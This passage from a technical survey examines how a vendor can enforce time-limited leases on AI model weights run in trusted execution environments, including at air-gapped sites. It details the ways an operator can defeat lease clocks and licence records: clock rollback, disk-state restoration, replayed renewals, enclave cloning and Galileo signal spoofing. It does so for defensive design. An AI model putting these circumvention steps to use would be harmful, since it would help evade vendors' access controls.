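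The last candidate is the trusted-time service of SGX, which Intel described as a way to enforce timer-based policies on offline machines. A protected program requested the time by calling `sgx_get_trusted_time`, and a separate component in the chipset supplied it over a protected channel. But Nasrullah and Anwar note that the operating system could delay the response.

The service is no longer a realistic option. Intel removed it from the Linux version of its SGX development kit in 2020, and states that server hardware never had the component that protected programs need to use it. In 2021, Intel told developers in *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces* that SGX had no function for trusted time on Linux servers. It suggested using a TPM and mentioned that some cloud providers use a remote time source. A remote party could once check the time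 service's state through Intel's older attestation service, but Intel shut that down on 2 April 2025, according to its *SGX Attestation Service Utilizing EPID*.

Physical access adds a risk to almost every clock on this list. Nasrullah and Anwar cite experiments in which a laser pointed at a quartz crystal changed its frequency. The crystal sits outside the processor chip, so a TEE doesn't protect it. They think existing detectors, which monitor a chip's clock signal for irregularities, could be extended to external crystals. Until someone does that, trusting these clocks means assuming that the operator leaves the crystal alone and hasn't broken into the TEE.

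### T-Lease: trusting the counter between interruptions

Trach and colleagues built T-LEASE on the time-stamp counter, which a protected program can read quickly and without help. The design relies on the attacker being unable to change the counter while the program is executing. To change it, the operating system must first interrupt the program and take over the processor. So during an uninterrupted stretch, which they call an epoch, nobody has reset or slowed the counter.

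To find out whether an epoch has ended, T-LEASE checks whether the program has been interrupted. When the operating system interrupts a program protected by SGX, the processor saves the program's current state, including the address of the next instruction, in a fixed area of protected memory. T-LEASE writes a zero, which is never a valid address there, into the field for that address. If the field is no longer zero when T-LEASE reads it later, the program has been interrupted.

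Each time it checks, the program reads the counter. If it has not been interrupted since the last check, it adds the difference between the two readings to the lease time already used. If it has been interrupted, it cannot measure how long the interruption lasted, so it treats the lease as lost and requests a new one from the granter. The request and the reply must both fall within the same epoch, or the operator could hold back the reply during an interruption.

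The granter may also run on an untrusted machine and so be interrupted too, but it doesn't need to start over. It leaves out the time it spent interrupted and continues counting, so the lease lasts longer in its records, which errs on the side of safety.

#### Checking the counter's speed

An attacker could also slow the counter during an interruption, and it would stay slow in the next epoch. T-LEASE therefore tests the counter's speed after every interruption by timing an operation of known length.

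Trach and colleagues check the counter's speed by timing six requests to the processor's random-number generator, which runs on its own clock. Timing simple arithmetic would not be enough, because the operating system can change the processor's speed through its power-management settings. If an attacker slowed the counter and the arithmetic by the same factor, the test would not detect the change. On the researchers' test machines, the six requests took between about 7,000 and 10,500 counts. The program aborts if a measurement falls outside that range.

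The range is wide enough that, in tests by Trach and colleagues, an attacker could slow the counter by about 40% or speed it up by about 45% and still have a good chance of passing. A counter that is 40% slow takes 40 hours to count 24 hours. To cover errors of 45% in both directions, they calculate that the granter's term would have to be 1.45/0.55 = 2.64 times the holder's. In their experiments they used a factor of 2, as a compromise between security and lease length.

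#### Closing the gap between check and use

T-LEASE uses Intel's Transactional Synchronization Extensions (TSX) to guard against an operator who freezes the program between a lease check and its answer. This works because a program protected by SGX can deliver results only by writing them to ordinary memory. T-LEASE puts the lease check and that write into one transaction, and if an interruption cancels the transaction, the result never appears in ordinary memory. In the first version, 79% of the transactions failed because the program and the thread that collected its results kept accessing the same memory. Adding a short pause to the collecting thread reduced this to 0.008%. The operator can still hold back a result after it reaches ordinary memory, but the program will have produced it within the lease.

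TSX is the most outdated part of the design. Hamidy, Philippaerts and Joosen (2023), in *T3E*, and Bettinger and colleagues (2025) call it deprecated, so a vendor shouldn't expect an operator's machine to have it. A newer SGX addition, AEX-Notify, at least lets a protected program run code of its own choosing whenever it resumes after an interruption. A leased model can tolerate the loss of TSX, since the worst case is one late answer each time the program is frozen.

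#### What it costs

Reading T-LEASE's timer takes about 30 nanoseconds if nothing interrupts the program, while a signed reading from a TPM takes 50 to 600 milliseconds, depending on the type of signature. T-LEASE's overhead stayed at or below 5% in most of the configurations that Trach and colleagues tried. When they used a TPM as the time source, interruptions forced the program to repeat the exchange 0.28 times per renewal on average. With T-LEASE's timer, repeats were rarer than one in a million for leases longer than 100 milliseconds.

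Slowness is a weak argument against using a TPM for an AI model, though. A database may check its lease thousands of times a second, but a model server could check once a minute, so half a second per check would hardly matter. The serious objection to the TPM is that the operator can delay its readings.

A more awkward drawback of T-LEASE is how often a leased model would have to contact the granter. A program with normal priority ran for 15 milliseconds on average before an interruption ended the epoch. With the highest priority and a specially configured operating system, the average rose to 650 milliseconds. Even at that rate, a model server would need a new lease about 133,000 times a day, and the vendor's 24-hour term would have little effect. T-LEASE works for servers in one data centre with leases of a fraction of a second, but not for a site that connects only once a day or has no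 network.

Trach and colleagues wrote that precise timing would be possible over much longer periods if the hardware had one more read-only register, which would go up whenever somebody changed the counter. If the hardware also revealed the counter's true frequency, the speed test would be unnecessary.

### Counters that the host cannot change

Newer TEEs, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. According to Bettinger and colleagues, TDX prevents software inside the virtual machine from writing to the counter. If the hypervisor changes the counter's offset while the virtual machine is stopped, the processor detects the change and reports an error when the machine is due to resume. They also report that with SecureTSC, a feature of SEV-SNP, changes that the hypervisor or another virtual machine makes to its own counter do not affect the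 protected machine's counter, which keeps rising steadily.

This counter solves most of the problem for a lease within one session. The program reads it directly, so the operator can't delay the reading. If the counter keeps rising while the host has paused the virtual machine, as this description implies, the program can measure the full gap when it resumes and count it against the lease. An interruption no longer forces a renewal, so a 24-hour lease can last 24 hours without a connection.

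A whole virtual machine, however, contains far more code than a small SGX program, so it is harder to audit, and a flaw in that code could let the operator change the expiry rule from within. Nasrullah and Anwar raise the same worry about Arm's TrustZone, which also gives its protected side a secure counter. Researchers regularly find bugs in TrustZone software, and an attacker who exploits one controls the clock along with everything else. Bettinger and colleagues note that research into attacks on TDX and SEV-SNP is still under way.

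If the host can leave the counter's protection off, the key broker has to require that protection in its policy before releasing the weight key. Otherwise the operator could start the same program with an unprotected counter.

### TimeSeal and T3E: rationing the use of each reading

Before these counters existed, researchers tried to fix the clocks available to SGX programs. TimeSeal (2019) built on Intel's trusted-time service, `sgx_get_trusted_time`, and ran several counting threads in the protected program to track time between the service's readings and make delay attacks harder. Because it depended on that service, it stopped being usable when the service did.

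T3E, by Hamidy and colleagues, gets its time from a TPM. At setup, the program obtains the current time from an outside authority and stores the difference between that time and the TPM's clock. It also verifies a chain of certificates from the TPM to its manufacturer, because the operator could otherwise present a software TPM that it wrote itself. From then on, the program regularly requests signed clock readings from the TPM, each with a nonce.

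To deal with delays, T3E limits how often the program may use one reading. Hamidy and colleagues calculate the limit as

c_max = (average time between TPM readings) / (average time per use).

On the fastest machine tested, a clock reading took 30 milliseconds, so a one-millisecond task could use each reading 30 times. On the slowest, readings took up to about 400 milliseconds on average. When the uses run out, the program stalls until a new reading arrives, so an operator who delays the readings slows down their own service.

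For a leased model, the limit keeps the overrun small instead of open-ended. Suppose the lease ends on day 30, and the program allows 500 answers per clock reading and keeps only one request for a reading open at a time. An operator who receives a reading on day 10 but doesn't deliver it until day 40 can save up to 500 unused answers from the previous reading, and gets another 500 by delivering the late one. The next reading shows day 40 and ends the lease. The operator therefore gets at most 1,000 answers after day 30, however long it spreads them out.

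Bettinger and colleagues object that nobody can set the limit well, because the right value depends on the code, the hardware and how busy the service is. A limit that is too low stalls an honest server during busy hours, while one that is too high leaves room for delays. Hamidy and colleagues admit that their method is less suitable for programs that rarely ask for the time, because such programs may take a long time to notice a delay. That weakness hardly matters for a lease, since the operator gains nothing from an idle model.

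The TPM clock's adjustable speed is a more serious problem. The use limit doesn't prevent an operator from slowing the clock by a third before the program starts. To detect this, the program would have to compare the TPM clock with another clock, most obviously a protected processor counter.

### Triad and TriHaRd: asking other machines

Another approach, proposed in *Triad* (Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer, 2023), is to run three time servers on a local network, each inside an SGX enclave. A server keeps the current time in protected memory and updates it from the time-stamp counter many times per millisecond. After an interruption, it marks its time as tainted, stops answering requests and gets the time from one of the other two. If all three are tainted at once, they get it from an external source that the attacker doesn't control.

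To detect a slowed counter, each server counts how many additions the processor completes in two milliseconds and shuts down if the result is more than 5% off. Trach and colleagues rejected this test because the operating system can change the processor's speed. Fernandez and colleagues proposed a second check, based on the time it takes to read main memory, but left its evaluation to later work.

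The designers didn't publish their code or test the design against attacks. Bettinger and colleagues wrote their own version, published the code and tested it against attacks. They found the weak point in calibration, when a server learns how many counts of its own counter make up a second. The server asks the external time source to wait for a set period before replying, then compares that period with its counter. An attacker on the network can't read or forge these messages, but can delay some of them, which makes the server miscalculate its counter's speed.

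Delaying selected replies by 100 milliseconds made the attacked server's clock lose 91 milliseconds every second. At that rate, a 24-hour lease would last about 26 hours and 24 minutes. When interruptions were frequent, the server kept querying its peers and returned to roughly the right time. Fernandez and colleagues had prepared for an attacker who causes too many interruptions, but an operator who controls the operating system can also suppress them, and then nothing prompts the server to query its peers.

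A fast clock did more damage to the group. A Triad server that gets a later time from a peer adopts it, which prevents time from running backwards but makes all servers follow the fastest clock. One compromised server could therefore move the honest servers' clocks ahead. Under a lease, this would cut off customers who had done nothing wrong. Even without an attack, the clocks drifted by about 110 parts per million, or 9.5 seconds a day, because the calibration measured such short periods.

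In 2026, an enlarged team responded with a successor. Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2026), in *TriHaRd*, changed three things.

- Each server measures its counter against the external time source over a long period, for example 100 seconds, and afterwards makes only small corrections. A delay of a tenth of a second then distorts the result far less.
- Servers compare their clocks with one another but never copy a peer's time. Both sides have to agree that the clocks match, or the server stops giving out the time.
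- If nothing interrupts a server for 1.5 seconds, it taints its own time and starts a new round of checks, so an operator gains nothing by suppressing interruptions.

In a test of TriHaRd with three servers on one machine, the clock of the server under attack stayed within 130 microseconds of the correct time. The same kind of attack made a Triad server's clock lose 93 milliseconds every second. However, the attack left the TriHaRd server able to give out the time during only 60% of the test, compared with 99.98% for the honest servers. TriHaRd also ran on several cloud machines, but without attacks. Those machines lacked the feature needed to detect interruptions, so the detection was simulated.

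TriHaRd's guarantee requires that the attacker controls fewer than half of the servers, which means at most one out of three. That is a sensible assumption for a cloud service with many customers. At an air-gapped site, the operator owns all three machines and the cables between them, and can slow every clock by the same amount so that they still agree. The external time source would expose this, but the site can't reach it.

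For a leased model at such a site, the best clock while the program runs is a processor counter that the host can't change, and a TPM is useful as a second check. The program can stop as soon as either clock shows that the term is over. An operator then has to hold back both clocks to gain time, so delaying or slowing the TPM's readings alone isn't enough. However, a faulty clock that runs fast will occasionally end an honest operator's lease too soon, and the vendor has to be ready to issue a new one.

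## How are expired leases reused after a restart, and what prevents it?

A processor counter that the host can't change measures a lease well until the machine is switched off. At the next start, the counter begins at zero and the protected memory is empty. The program has lost s, the time of its last renewal request, so it can't calculate how much of the lease is left. It also has no record of which leases it has used or the latest date it has seen, and it can't determine how long the machine was off.

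To continue an existing lease after a restart, the program has to read its saved lease data from the operator's disk. Whoever controls the machine can restart the protected program at any time, give it an outdated copy of its data, and run several copies of it at once (Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017, *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*).

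### Why encrypting the stored state does not help

Programs in a TEE usually protect stored data by *sealing* it. The processor derives a key from its own secret and the program's fingerprint. The program uses this key to encrypt the file and add an authentication tag, a short code that only a holder of the key can compute. The operator can't read a sealed lease record, and the program can detect any change to it by checking the tag.

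But *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) points out that an old copy of the file also has a correct tag. The tag proves that the program wrote the file, but not that the file is the latest version. An operator who saves a copy on day 3 of a lease can restore it on day 29, and it will decrypt without an error. This is called a *rollback*.

The program could keep a hash of the newest file in protected memory and check the file on disk against it, but a restart erases the hash. *Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a restarting program can't distinguish a swapped disk from an ordinary crash. It gives the example of a program that allows ten password guesses and keeps the count on disk. An attacker can make a few guesses, crash the program, restore the disk from before the count went up, and repeat this indefinitely. An attacker could reset a lease's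 count of days just as easily.

Chu and colleagues distinguish *detection*, where the program notices old data and refuses to run on it, from *resistance*, where it also recovers the lost data from backups and continues. Detection is enough for a vendor enforcing an end date, because a rollback then only stops the program from running.

### Setting the date back before a start

Suppose a lease runs until 1 June. In July the operator sets the machine's date back to 15 May and starts the program. The program cannot compare the date with earlier clock readings, as a program that was already running could, because it has none in memory.

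The usual defence is to store the latest time seen and refuse to start if the clock shows an earlier one. Plexim's simulation software has a similar check. According to *What does the error message "system clock has been set back" mean?*, its licensing module blocks licences with an expiry date when the computer's date settings are inconsistent. Microsoft's *PlayReady Trusted Clocks* describes two kinds of clock that device makers can use with PlayReady, its copy protection for films and music. An "anti-rollback clock" can take its time from anywhere, but the software regularly verifies that it has advanced. A "secure clock" is tamper-resistant hardware that gets its time from an online service. Devices with neither may not handle time-limited licences at all.

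A record of the latest time gives only a lower bound on the current time. If the last entry is noon on 31 May, the operator can set the clock to one minute past noon, and the program will accept it even if a year has passed. The operator cannot use the same hours twice, because the record moves forward while the model runs. The lease therefore still runs out after its remaining hours of use, but the operator can choose when to use them.

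Even this depends on when the program saves the record. If it saves once an hour, the operator can run the model for 59 minutes, cut the power, set the clock back to the last entry and repeat. Chu and colleagues warn of the same problem in the password program, where a well-timed crash can lose a count that hasn't been saved, even if nobody tampers with the disk. The program should therefore record each hour as used before it begins. An honest operator then loses up to an hour of the lease in every power cut.

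### Restoring an old copy of the record

An operator who can restore the disk from an old copy can restore the latest-time record with it. Microsoft's *Best Practices for License Policies* describes a user who has rented two films, with licences that end on 30 August and 30 September 2018. The user copies the whole licence store, sets the clock back to 1 August and restores the copy, and both films then play.

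Microsoft's remedy is to give each licence a start date as well. No single date then falls within both rental periods, so the user needs a separate copy of the store for each period, which becomes tedious with hundreds of films. This does almost nothing to protect a leased model, because every lease opens the same weights and the user needs only one false date and one matching copy of the disk.

A better defence needs a small piece of storage that the operator can't restore to an earlier state. One example is a *monotonic counter*, a hardware counter that can only go up. Brandenburger and colleagues describe how a program uses one.

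1. Before saving its record, the program raises the counter, say from 41 to 42, and puts the number 42 into the sealed file.
2. After a restart, it loads the file and reads the counter. If both show 42, the file is the newest one.
3. If the operator has restored an older file, the file contains 37 and the counter still shows 42, so the program refuses to continue.

The operator can't change the number in the file, because that would break the authentication tag, and can't turn the counter back.

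#### Finding a counter

Early versions of SGX had trusted counters, but Intel removed the interface for them and for trusted time from its Linux development kit, keeping it only for Windows. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, note that the newer TDX and SEV have no trusted counters. The remaining options are a TPM, which is a separate security module, or a protected area in some flash storage. *CRISP* (2024) prefers the flash storage because it lasts longer and responds faster than the other off-the-shelf counters it compares.

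Researchers' usual objections to hardware counters, that they are too slow and wear out too soon, apply to databases that update the counter constantly. Sommer and colleagues cite delays of 60 to 250 milliseconds per update for SGX counters, and say that they wear out within days. At 250 milliseconds each, a day of non-stop use comes to 345,600 updates, which a lease record saved once an hour would take 39 years to reach. Brandenburger and colleagues consider a delay of several milliseconds acceptable for digital rights management, which is close to what a model vendor is doing.

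A program that can reach the vendor's server doesn't need a counter in the machine. In *Fidelius* (2018), a system for protecting data from compromised web browsers, the server keeps a revision number and sends it to the protected program after attestation. If the stored data has a different number, someone has rolled it back or deleted it.

A group of machines can also keep one another's counters. *ROTE* shows that an attacker has to reset every participating machine to its initial state to defeat this scheme. At an air-gapped site, one operator owns all the machines and can reset them all.

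A counter identifies the newest record but doesn't track the date, so its value is the same whether the machine has been off for an hour or a year.

### Presenting an old renewal again

Instead of restoring the program's own data, the operator can save a renewal message from the vendor and present it again later, which is called a *replay*. A renewal signed in March still has a valid signature in July.

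The nonce in the renewal cycle described earlier prevents this reuse, because no recorded reply matches a new request. This works as long as the nonce stays in protected memory. But if a courier takes a week to bring the reply to an air-gapped site and the power fails in the meantime, the program loses the nonce and has to reject a genuine renewal. If the program saves the nonce to disk instead, the operator can later restore that copy and use the same reply again, unless a monotonic counter protects the file.

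Serial numbers are an alternative for licences that a vendor signs in advance. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes them for AI chips that work only with a licence. Each licence names one chip, and its number must be larger than that of any licence the chip has already used. The chip stores the number in non-volatile memory before it starts work. Naming the chip prevents the owner from using one licence on many chips, and the rising number prevents reuse on the same chip. If the owner could restore the memory to an earlier state, however, the chip would accept an old licence again.

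### Running several copies on one lease

An operator can also start the program twice, without tampering with the clock, the disk or the messages. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 SGX programs and designs and found 14 vulnerable to this kind of cloning. Three of the 14 used monotonic counters and were safe against rollback.

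The counters don't help because both copies start from the newest record. If the file and the counter both hold the number 42, each copy finds a match and continues. Both can open the file because the sealing key depends only on the machine and the program's identity, and SGX offers no way to distinguish two copies of the same program. According to *No Forking Way* (2023), an earlier paper by the same group, the attack works only if the copies run at the same time between two updates of the state. Ten copies could get ten machine-days out of a lease with one day of running time left, if there are enough GPUs to load the weights ten times.

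Sealed files do not open on another machine, so this kind of cloning only works within one computer. CloneBuster, a tool by the same researchers, lets a program check for copies of itself on that computer. The program fills a chosen part of the processor's cache with data and measures how quickly it can read the data back. A copy uses the same part of the cache and pushes the data out, which slows the reads. In the researchers' tests, CloneBuster scored up to 0.99 on a measure that combines missed copies and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Proof of Luck, a blockchain project, takes a cruder approach and reserves all of the machine's monotonic counters when it starts. With no counters left, a second copy can't start, and neither can any other program that needs one.

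For a leased model, the most direct defence is never to write the weight key to disk. Each copy generates its own key pair when it starts, so a second copy can't decrypt the key broker's reply to the first and has to request the weight key itself. If the lease also names a copy's new public key, it is valid only for that running copy. The vendor can then see how many copies request the key, and needs a rule for when to refuse.

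### Last-Level Defense: one lease, one running copy

Triad's designers and two colleagues worked out such a rule in *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (Fernandez, Brito and colleagues, 2023). The paper first explains why a server can't simply ask the running copy whether it is still alive before letting another one start. If no answer comes, the old copy may have crashed, or the attacker may be holding back its messages. If the server starts a new copy, two may be running at once, but if it waits for an answer, it may wait forever.

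A lease solves this because the server only has to wait until the term ends. In Last-Level Defense, each new copy picks a random identification number, attests itself and requests the lease for its service. If another copy has an active lease, the server refuses and the new copy shuts down. A layer of code inside the enclave checks the lease at least once a second and before any system call that could let results out.

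The rule is that at most one copy has an active lease at any moment. Since clocks are never exact, the server adds a waiting time. If every clock is within ε of the true time, a program checks its lease every P seconds, and the old lease ends at time L, then the server grants the lease to another copy no earlier than

L + 2ε + P.

With clocks accurate to a tenth of a second and a check every second, the extra wait is 1.2 seconds.

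The server's list of leases now needs protection, because restoring an old version could free a lease that is still in use. Fernandez and colleagues store the list in a database on several machines, a majority of which must confirm each change. Each machine has a monotonic counter that goes up with every write, and the database file contains the current value, so after a rollback the file no longer matches the counter.

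The attacker might also start a second copy of the database program, so the counter's value includes the identification number of the copy in charge. A new copy tries to raise the counter by one and enter its own number, and quits if the write fails. If the write succeeds, it waits P + 4ε before doing any work. During that time the old copy makes its regular check, finds a different number and stops. The configuration also lists the permitted counter devices, so the attacker can't bring in a new machine with a fresh counter. Fernandez and colleagues used a program to check about 450 million states of a simplified model of this procedure, and report that none had two copies in charge at once.

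Full protection reduced the performance of the replicated database by 43% to 49%, mainly because each counter update took about 40 milliseconds. It reduced the performance of MariaDB, an ordinary database server running under such a lease, by less than 12%. A model server changes its stored state far less often than a database, so the slowdown should matter even less for it.

The clock is the weak point for an offline site. The paper assumes a trusted source of time and leaves building one to other work, suggesting an external time server as the fallback. A vendor can easily arrange this if it runs the lease server on its own premises. At an air-gapped site, the counters still protect the lease server's list of leases, but the server can't determine when a lease has expired.

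### A machine that was off for 60 days

For example, a program receives a lease on day 0 that expires on day 30. The operator shuts the machine down on day 29 and restarts it on day 89.

| What the program uses | If the operator leaves the date alone | If the operator cheats |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's date | Lease expired | Up to 30 more days, after every restart |
| A counter that starts at zero, and no stored record | 30 days left | 30 more days, after every restart |
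| A TPM clock that keeps its value | 1 day left | 1 more day |
| The date and an unprotected latest-time record | Lease expired | Up to 30 more days, after every restart |
| The date and a latest-time record protected by a monotonic counter | Lease expired | 1 more day |
| A renewal with a fresh nonce | No lease until the vendor approves | No extra time |

A program that relies on an ordinary clock correctly detects that the lease is over if the operator is honest, but a dishonest operator can set the date back to day 0 and get the full term again.

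An interval clock alone mismeasures a lease's age after a restart, even if nobody tampers with it. A processor counter starts over at boot, so a badly designed program would count the full 30 days again. A TPM keeps its clock value through a restart, but the manual for tpm2-tools' *tpm2_readclock*, which reads this clock, explains that it counts only time with the power on. If the machine is off for 60 of the first 89 days, the clock shows 29 days and the program allows one more day of use. The operator could save that day for years by leaving the machine off. Clearing the TPM also resets the clock to zero, so the program has to refuse the lease if the reading is unexpectedly low.

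With a *stored latest-time record*, the program compares the clock with the last date it recorded, day 29. If the clock shows day 89, the lease has expired and the program stops. If the operator has set the clock back to just after the last entry, the program allows one more day. Without a monotonic counter, the operator can restore a copy of the record from day 0, set the clock back to that date, and start the lease over.

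Nothing under the operator's control reliably shows that the machine was off for 60 days. The battery-backed clock counted the days, but the operator can reset it. Interpreting the machine's own records more strictly can't remove the lease's last day, so the operator can still use it even if the vendor withdrew permission on day 40.

*Nonce-based renewal* prevents reuse of an expired lease because the program doesn't continue the old lease after a restart. It starts with no permission, generates a nonce and asks the vendor, whose own clock shows day 89, for a new lease. The vendor issues one or declines, regardless of the machine's date or any files the operator has restored.

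A vendor can prevent a lease from being reused after a restart by having the program keep the weight key and the lease only in memory. Another way is to use a TPM, which counts its own resets. The tpm2-tools command *tpm2_policycountertimer* makes an authorisation depend on that count. If an authorisation is valid only while the count is 12, switching the machine off and on raises the count to 13 and the authorisation fails. If the program crashes while the machine stays on, the count doesn't change, but the TPM's clock keeps running, so the program can still measure how long it was down.

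### What strict rules cost an honest operator

Requiring a new authorisation at every start adds little delay at a connected site. Sommer and colleagues measured about 188 milliseconds for a complete attestation in their system. At an air-gapped site, the same rule means that a one-second power cut can leave the operator without the model for days, while a courier takes the request out and brings the answer back. Backup power makes this rarer, but the operator also has to restart machines for firmware updates and repairs.

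The vendor can instead let the program resume a lease from a record protected by a monotonic counter. The vendor then accepts that time with the power off may not count toward the lease, so the operator could save unused days for later. Even this milder rule can hurt an honest operator. If the power fails after the program raises the counter but before it saves the new record, the two don't match at the next start, and the program treats the crash as a rollback. Brandenburger and colleagues mention more elaborate saving procedures that avoid this. For a leased model, asking the vendor for a new lease in those rare cases may be enough.

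Replacing hardware is harder because the sealed record opens only on the old processor and the counter stays in the old machine. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) presents TALOS, which moves a running enclave to another machine together with its counter values and ends the process if the new machine doesn't load them correctly. But a machine with a burnt-out main board can't transfer anything, so the vendor has to issue a new lease.

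If the vendor also allows only one running copy, it has to wait for the old machine's lease to end before issuing a new one, because it can't verify that the machine is broken. In Last-Level Defense, that wait lasts seconds. If a machine with a 30-day lease fails on day 3, the wait is 27 days. Rather than wait that long, the vendor will probably accept the risk of two copies or ask for the old parts.

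Operators routinely restore backups after failed updates, but a strict counter rule treats every restored file as an attack. Burke and colleagues built REBOUND to permit legitimate restores. A trusted monitor checks whether the rules allow the user to restore that version, records the reason in a tamper-evident log, and saves the old version as a new state with a higher counter value. The counter never decreases, and an administrator can exclude versions with known flaws. In tests with a software release pipeline, REBOUND added less than a second to simple builds and under 5% to the time for complex ones. A vendor could avoid much of the problem by keeping the lease record in a separate file, so that the operator can restore settings and logs freely.

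Clock checks also raise false alarms. IBM's *'License error: System clock setback detected' on Microsoft Windows XP* says the most likely cause in networked installations is a difference between the clocks of the licence server and the other machines. The software company Numerical Innovations, in its support post *When I entered my trial license key*, tells users to look for files dated in the future, which remain if someone once set the clock forward.

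A protected latest-time record makes that mistake worse, because the operator can't delete the entry. If a technician types 2062 instead of 2026 and the program saves the date, every correct date looks like a rollback, and the model won't start for 36 years. Correcting the record therefore requires a signed command from the vendor. That command has to contain a fresh nonce and name the machine, or the operator could keep a copy and reuse it before every start.

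## How can a site with no network learn today's date?

A vendor can sign the statement "it is now 1 June" and send it to an air-gapped site on a disk. If the vendor never signs a date in advance, the program that checks the signature can confirm that today is 1 June or later, but not how much later, because the operator may have held the disk for months before loading it.

A signed date is therefore a lower bound on the real date. The program can raise the bound by adding the time that its protected counter has measured since it accepted the statement. If the statement is dated 1 June and the counter has measured nine days, today's date must be 10 June or later. Like a delayed clock reading, this bound can show that a lease has expired but not that it is still valid.

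The operator can also withhold newer dates, so a program that treats them as optional will never receive one that ends its lease. Signed dates help only if the program stops when none arrives. For example, the vendor could let each date cover seven days of running. Even then, an operator can switch the machine off in June, collect the dates as they come in, and enter them one by one in October. If the program keeps a protected latest-time record, the operator can delay the running time this way but can't increase it.

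This limit applies to every one-way message about time, whatever the cryptography. Narula and Humphreys (2017), in *Requirements for Secure Clock Synchronization*, model a receiver that notes when a dated message arrives. Leaving out measurement noise and renaming their symbols, the receiver's clock on arrival shows

z = t + d − b,

where t is the sending time written in the message, d is the delay on the way, and b is how far the receiver's clock lags behind the true time. The receiver knows z and t, so it can calculate only the difference d − b. If a message dated 1 June arrives at once on a machine with a correct clock, d and b are both zero. If the operator presents the same message on 1 July, on a machine whose clock it has set back by 30 days, d and b are both 30 days. The difference is zero in both cases, and the program sees exactly the same thing.

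The table compares four channels through which time can enter an air-gapped site.

| Channel | Accuracy if nobody interferes | Who could falsify it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed date on a disk | As old as the delivery, often days | Only the holder of the signing key can forge it; the operator can present it late | The model stops when its allowance runs out |
| One-way network link | Seconds | The same; the operator can record the stream and play it later | The model stops if the outage outlasts the allowance |
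| Satellite signal | Tens of nanoseconds | The operator, who controls the antenna | Without reception, the program gets no new date |
| Sealed clock with its own battery | About ten minutes a year for an ordinary crystal | Anyone who breaks the seal and extracts the signing key | The model stops until a replacement arrives |

### One-way links

A *data diode* is a network device that lets data through in only one direction, for instance because it has a light source on one side and only a light sensor on the other. It could bring a signed date into the site every few seconds without letting any data out.

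While the program is running, the operator gains nothing by slowing this stream down. If the dates advance by one day while the protected counter measures two, the program uses the counter. But a restart resets the counter to zero, so the operator can switch the machine off for a year, record the stream meanwhile, and then play it back from the point where the machine stopped.

Nasrullah and Anwar describe a cruder attack on NTP's broadcast mode, in which a server sends out the time without waiting for requests. Researchers replayed recorded messages and kept a computer's clock stuck at one time. A program that stores the latest date it has received would reject these repeats, but it would accept a recording that starts a year late and then plays at normal speed.

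### Satellite time

Navigation satellites have atomic clocks, and Narula and Humphreys put the accuracy of a receiver on the ground at a few tens of nanoseconds, far better than a lease needs. But a lease also needs a signal that the operator can't fake, and ordinary civilian signals can be faked. According to Nasrullah and Anwar, someone with physical access can unplug the receiver's antenna and connect a cheap device that generates a false signal. The operator of an air-gapped site always has that access.

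Galileo, the European Union's satellite system, now offers some protection. Its authentication service, OSNMA, became operational on 24 July 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025). Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks on Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication*, explain how it works:

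1. In one 30-second block, the satellite sends its navigation data.
2. In the next block it sends a tag, a short code computed from the data with a key that is still secret.
3. In the block after that it publishes the key, and the receiver can check the tag.

The keys form a chain, like the hourly secrets of Rivest and colleagues' trusted agents. A receiver can therefore work out older keys from a new one, but nobody can work out the next key.

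Once a key is public, anyone can compute valid tags for invented data. A tag therefore authenticates data only if it arrived before the key's release, which the receiver needs a clock to judge. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) require a receiver to know Galileo's time beforehand to within 30 seconds, or 330 seconds if it uses only special tags whose keys are released later. Otherwise the protocol "shall not be used". For receivers that have just started, the guidelines suggest a battery-backed clock, an external clock or a secure network connection. OSNMA thus assumes that the receiver already knows the approximate time, which is what the air-gapped site is trying to learn.

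Wang and colleagues set a commercial receiver's clock back to match an old recording of Galileo signals, then played the recording to the receiver when it had just started. The signals passed the OSNMA check. They also used an old published key to forge new messages and made a software receiver report whatever location they chose. The guidelines recommend protecting the receiver and antenna against tampering, which makes sense when the operator wants the correct time, as a ship's captain does. A vendor can't rely on that protection, because the operator may be the one tampering.

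OSNMA could still supply free signed dates. Nobody outside the Galileo system knows a key before it is published, so a program can confirm that a key's date has arrived by tracing the key back through the chain. Galileo broadcasts a new key every 30 seconds, which the site can receive without a cable. But this is again only a lower bound on the date, since the operator can store keys too. The program would also need a reference value that Galileo distributes over the internet. According to the guidelines, this value is expected to change less than about once every ten years, so a courier could bring the new one.

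Stronger services don't remove the limit. Galileo is preparing one that authenticates the distance measurement as well as the data, but its users will need files from the internet. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) lists only the restricted governmental service as authenticating signals in real time. That service is also a one-way broadcast, so Narula and Humphreys' argument about delay still applies. Reception can also be a problem, because a shielded room blocks the signal and a roof antenna needs a cable into the secure area.

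### Asking for the time

If the program can ask a question and get an answer, it can limit how old the answer is. Suppose it sends a nonce when its protected counter reads s, and receives a reply when the counter reads r. The reply contains the nonce and a signed time t. The server must have signed the reply between those two moments, so on arrival the true time lies between

t and t + (r − s).

If the round trip takes two seconds, the program can determine the time to within two seconds. If the operator holds the reply back for a day, the program measures a round trip of about a day and can either request the time again or assume the latest possible time. Narula and Humphreys show that a protocol has to measure the round trip to detect such a delay.

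Measuring a message's round-trip time isn't enough on its own for provable security. Clock protocols usually assume that a message takes as long in one direction as in the other. *Encryption is Futile* (2018) explains that an attacker can make the clock wrong by delaying messages in only one direction, even if every message is genuine. This error matters for power grids, which need accuracy well below a millisecond. A lease can tolerate it, because the program can subtract the whole round-trip time from the operator's lease.

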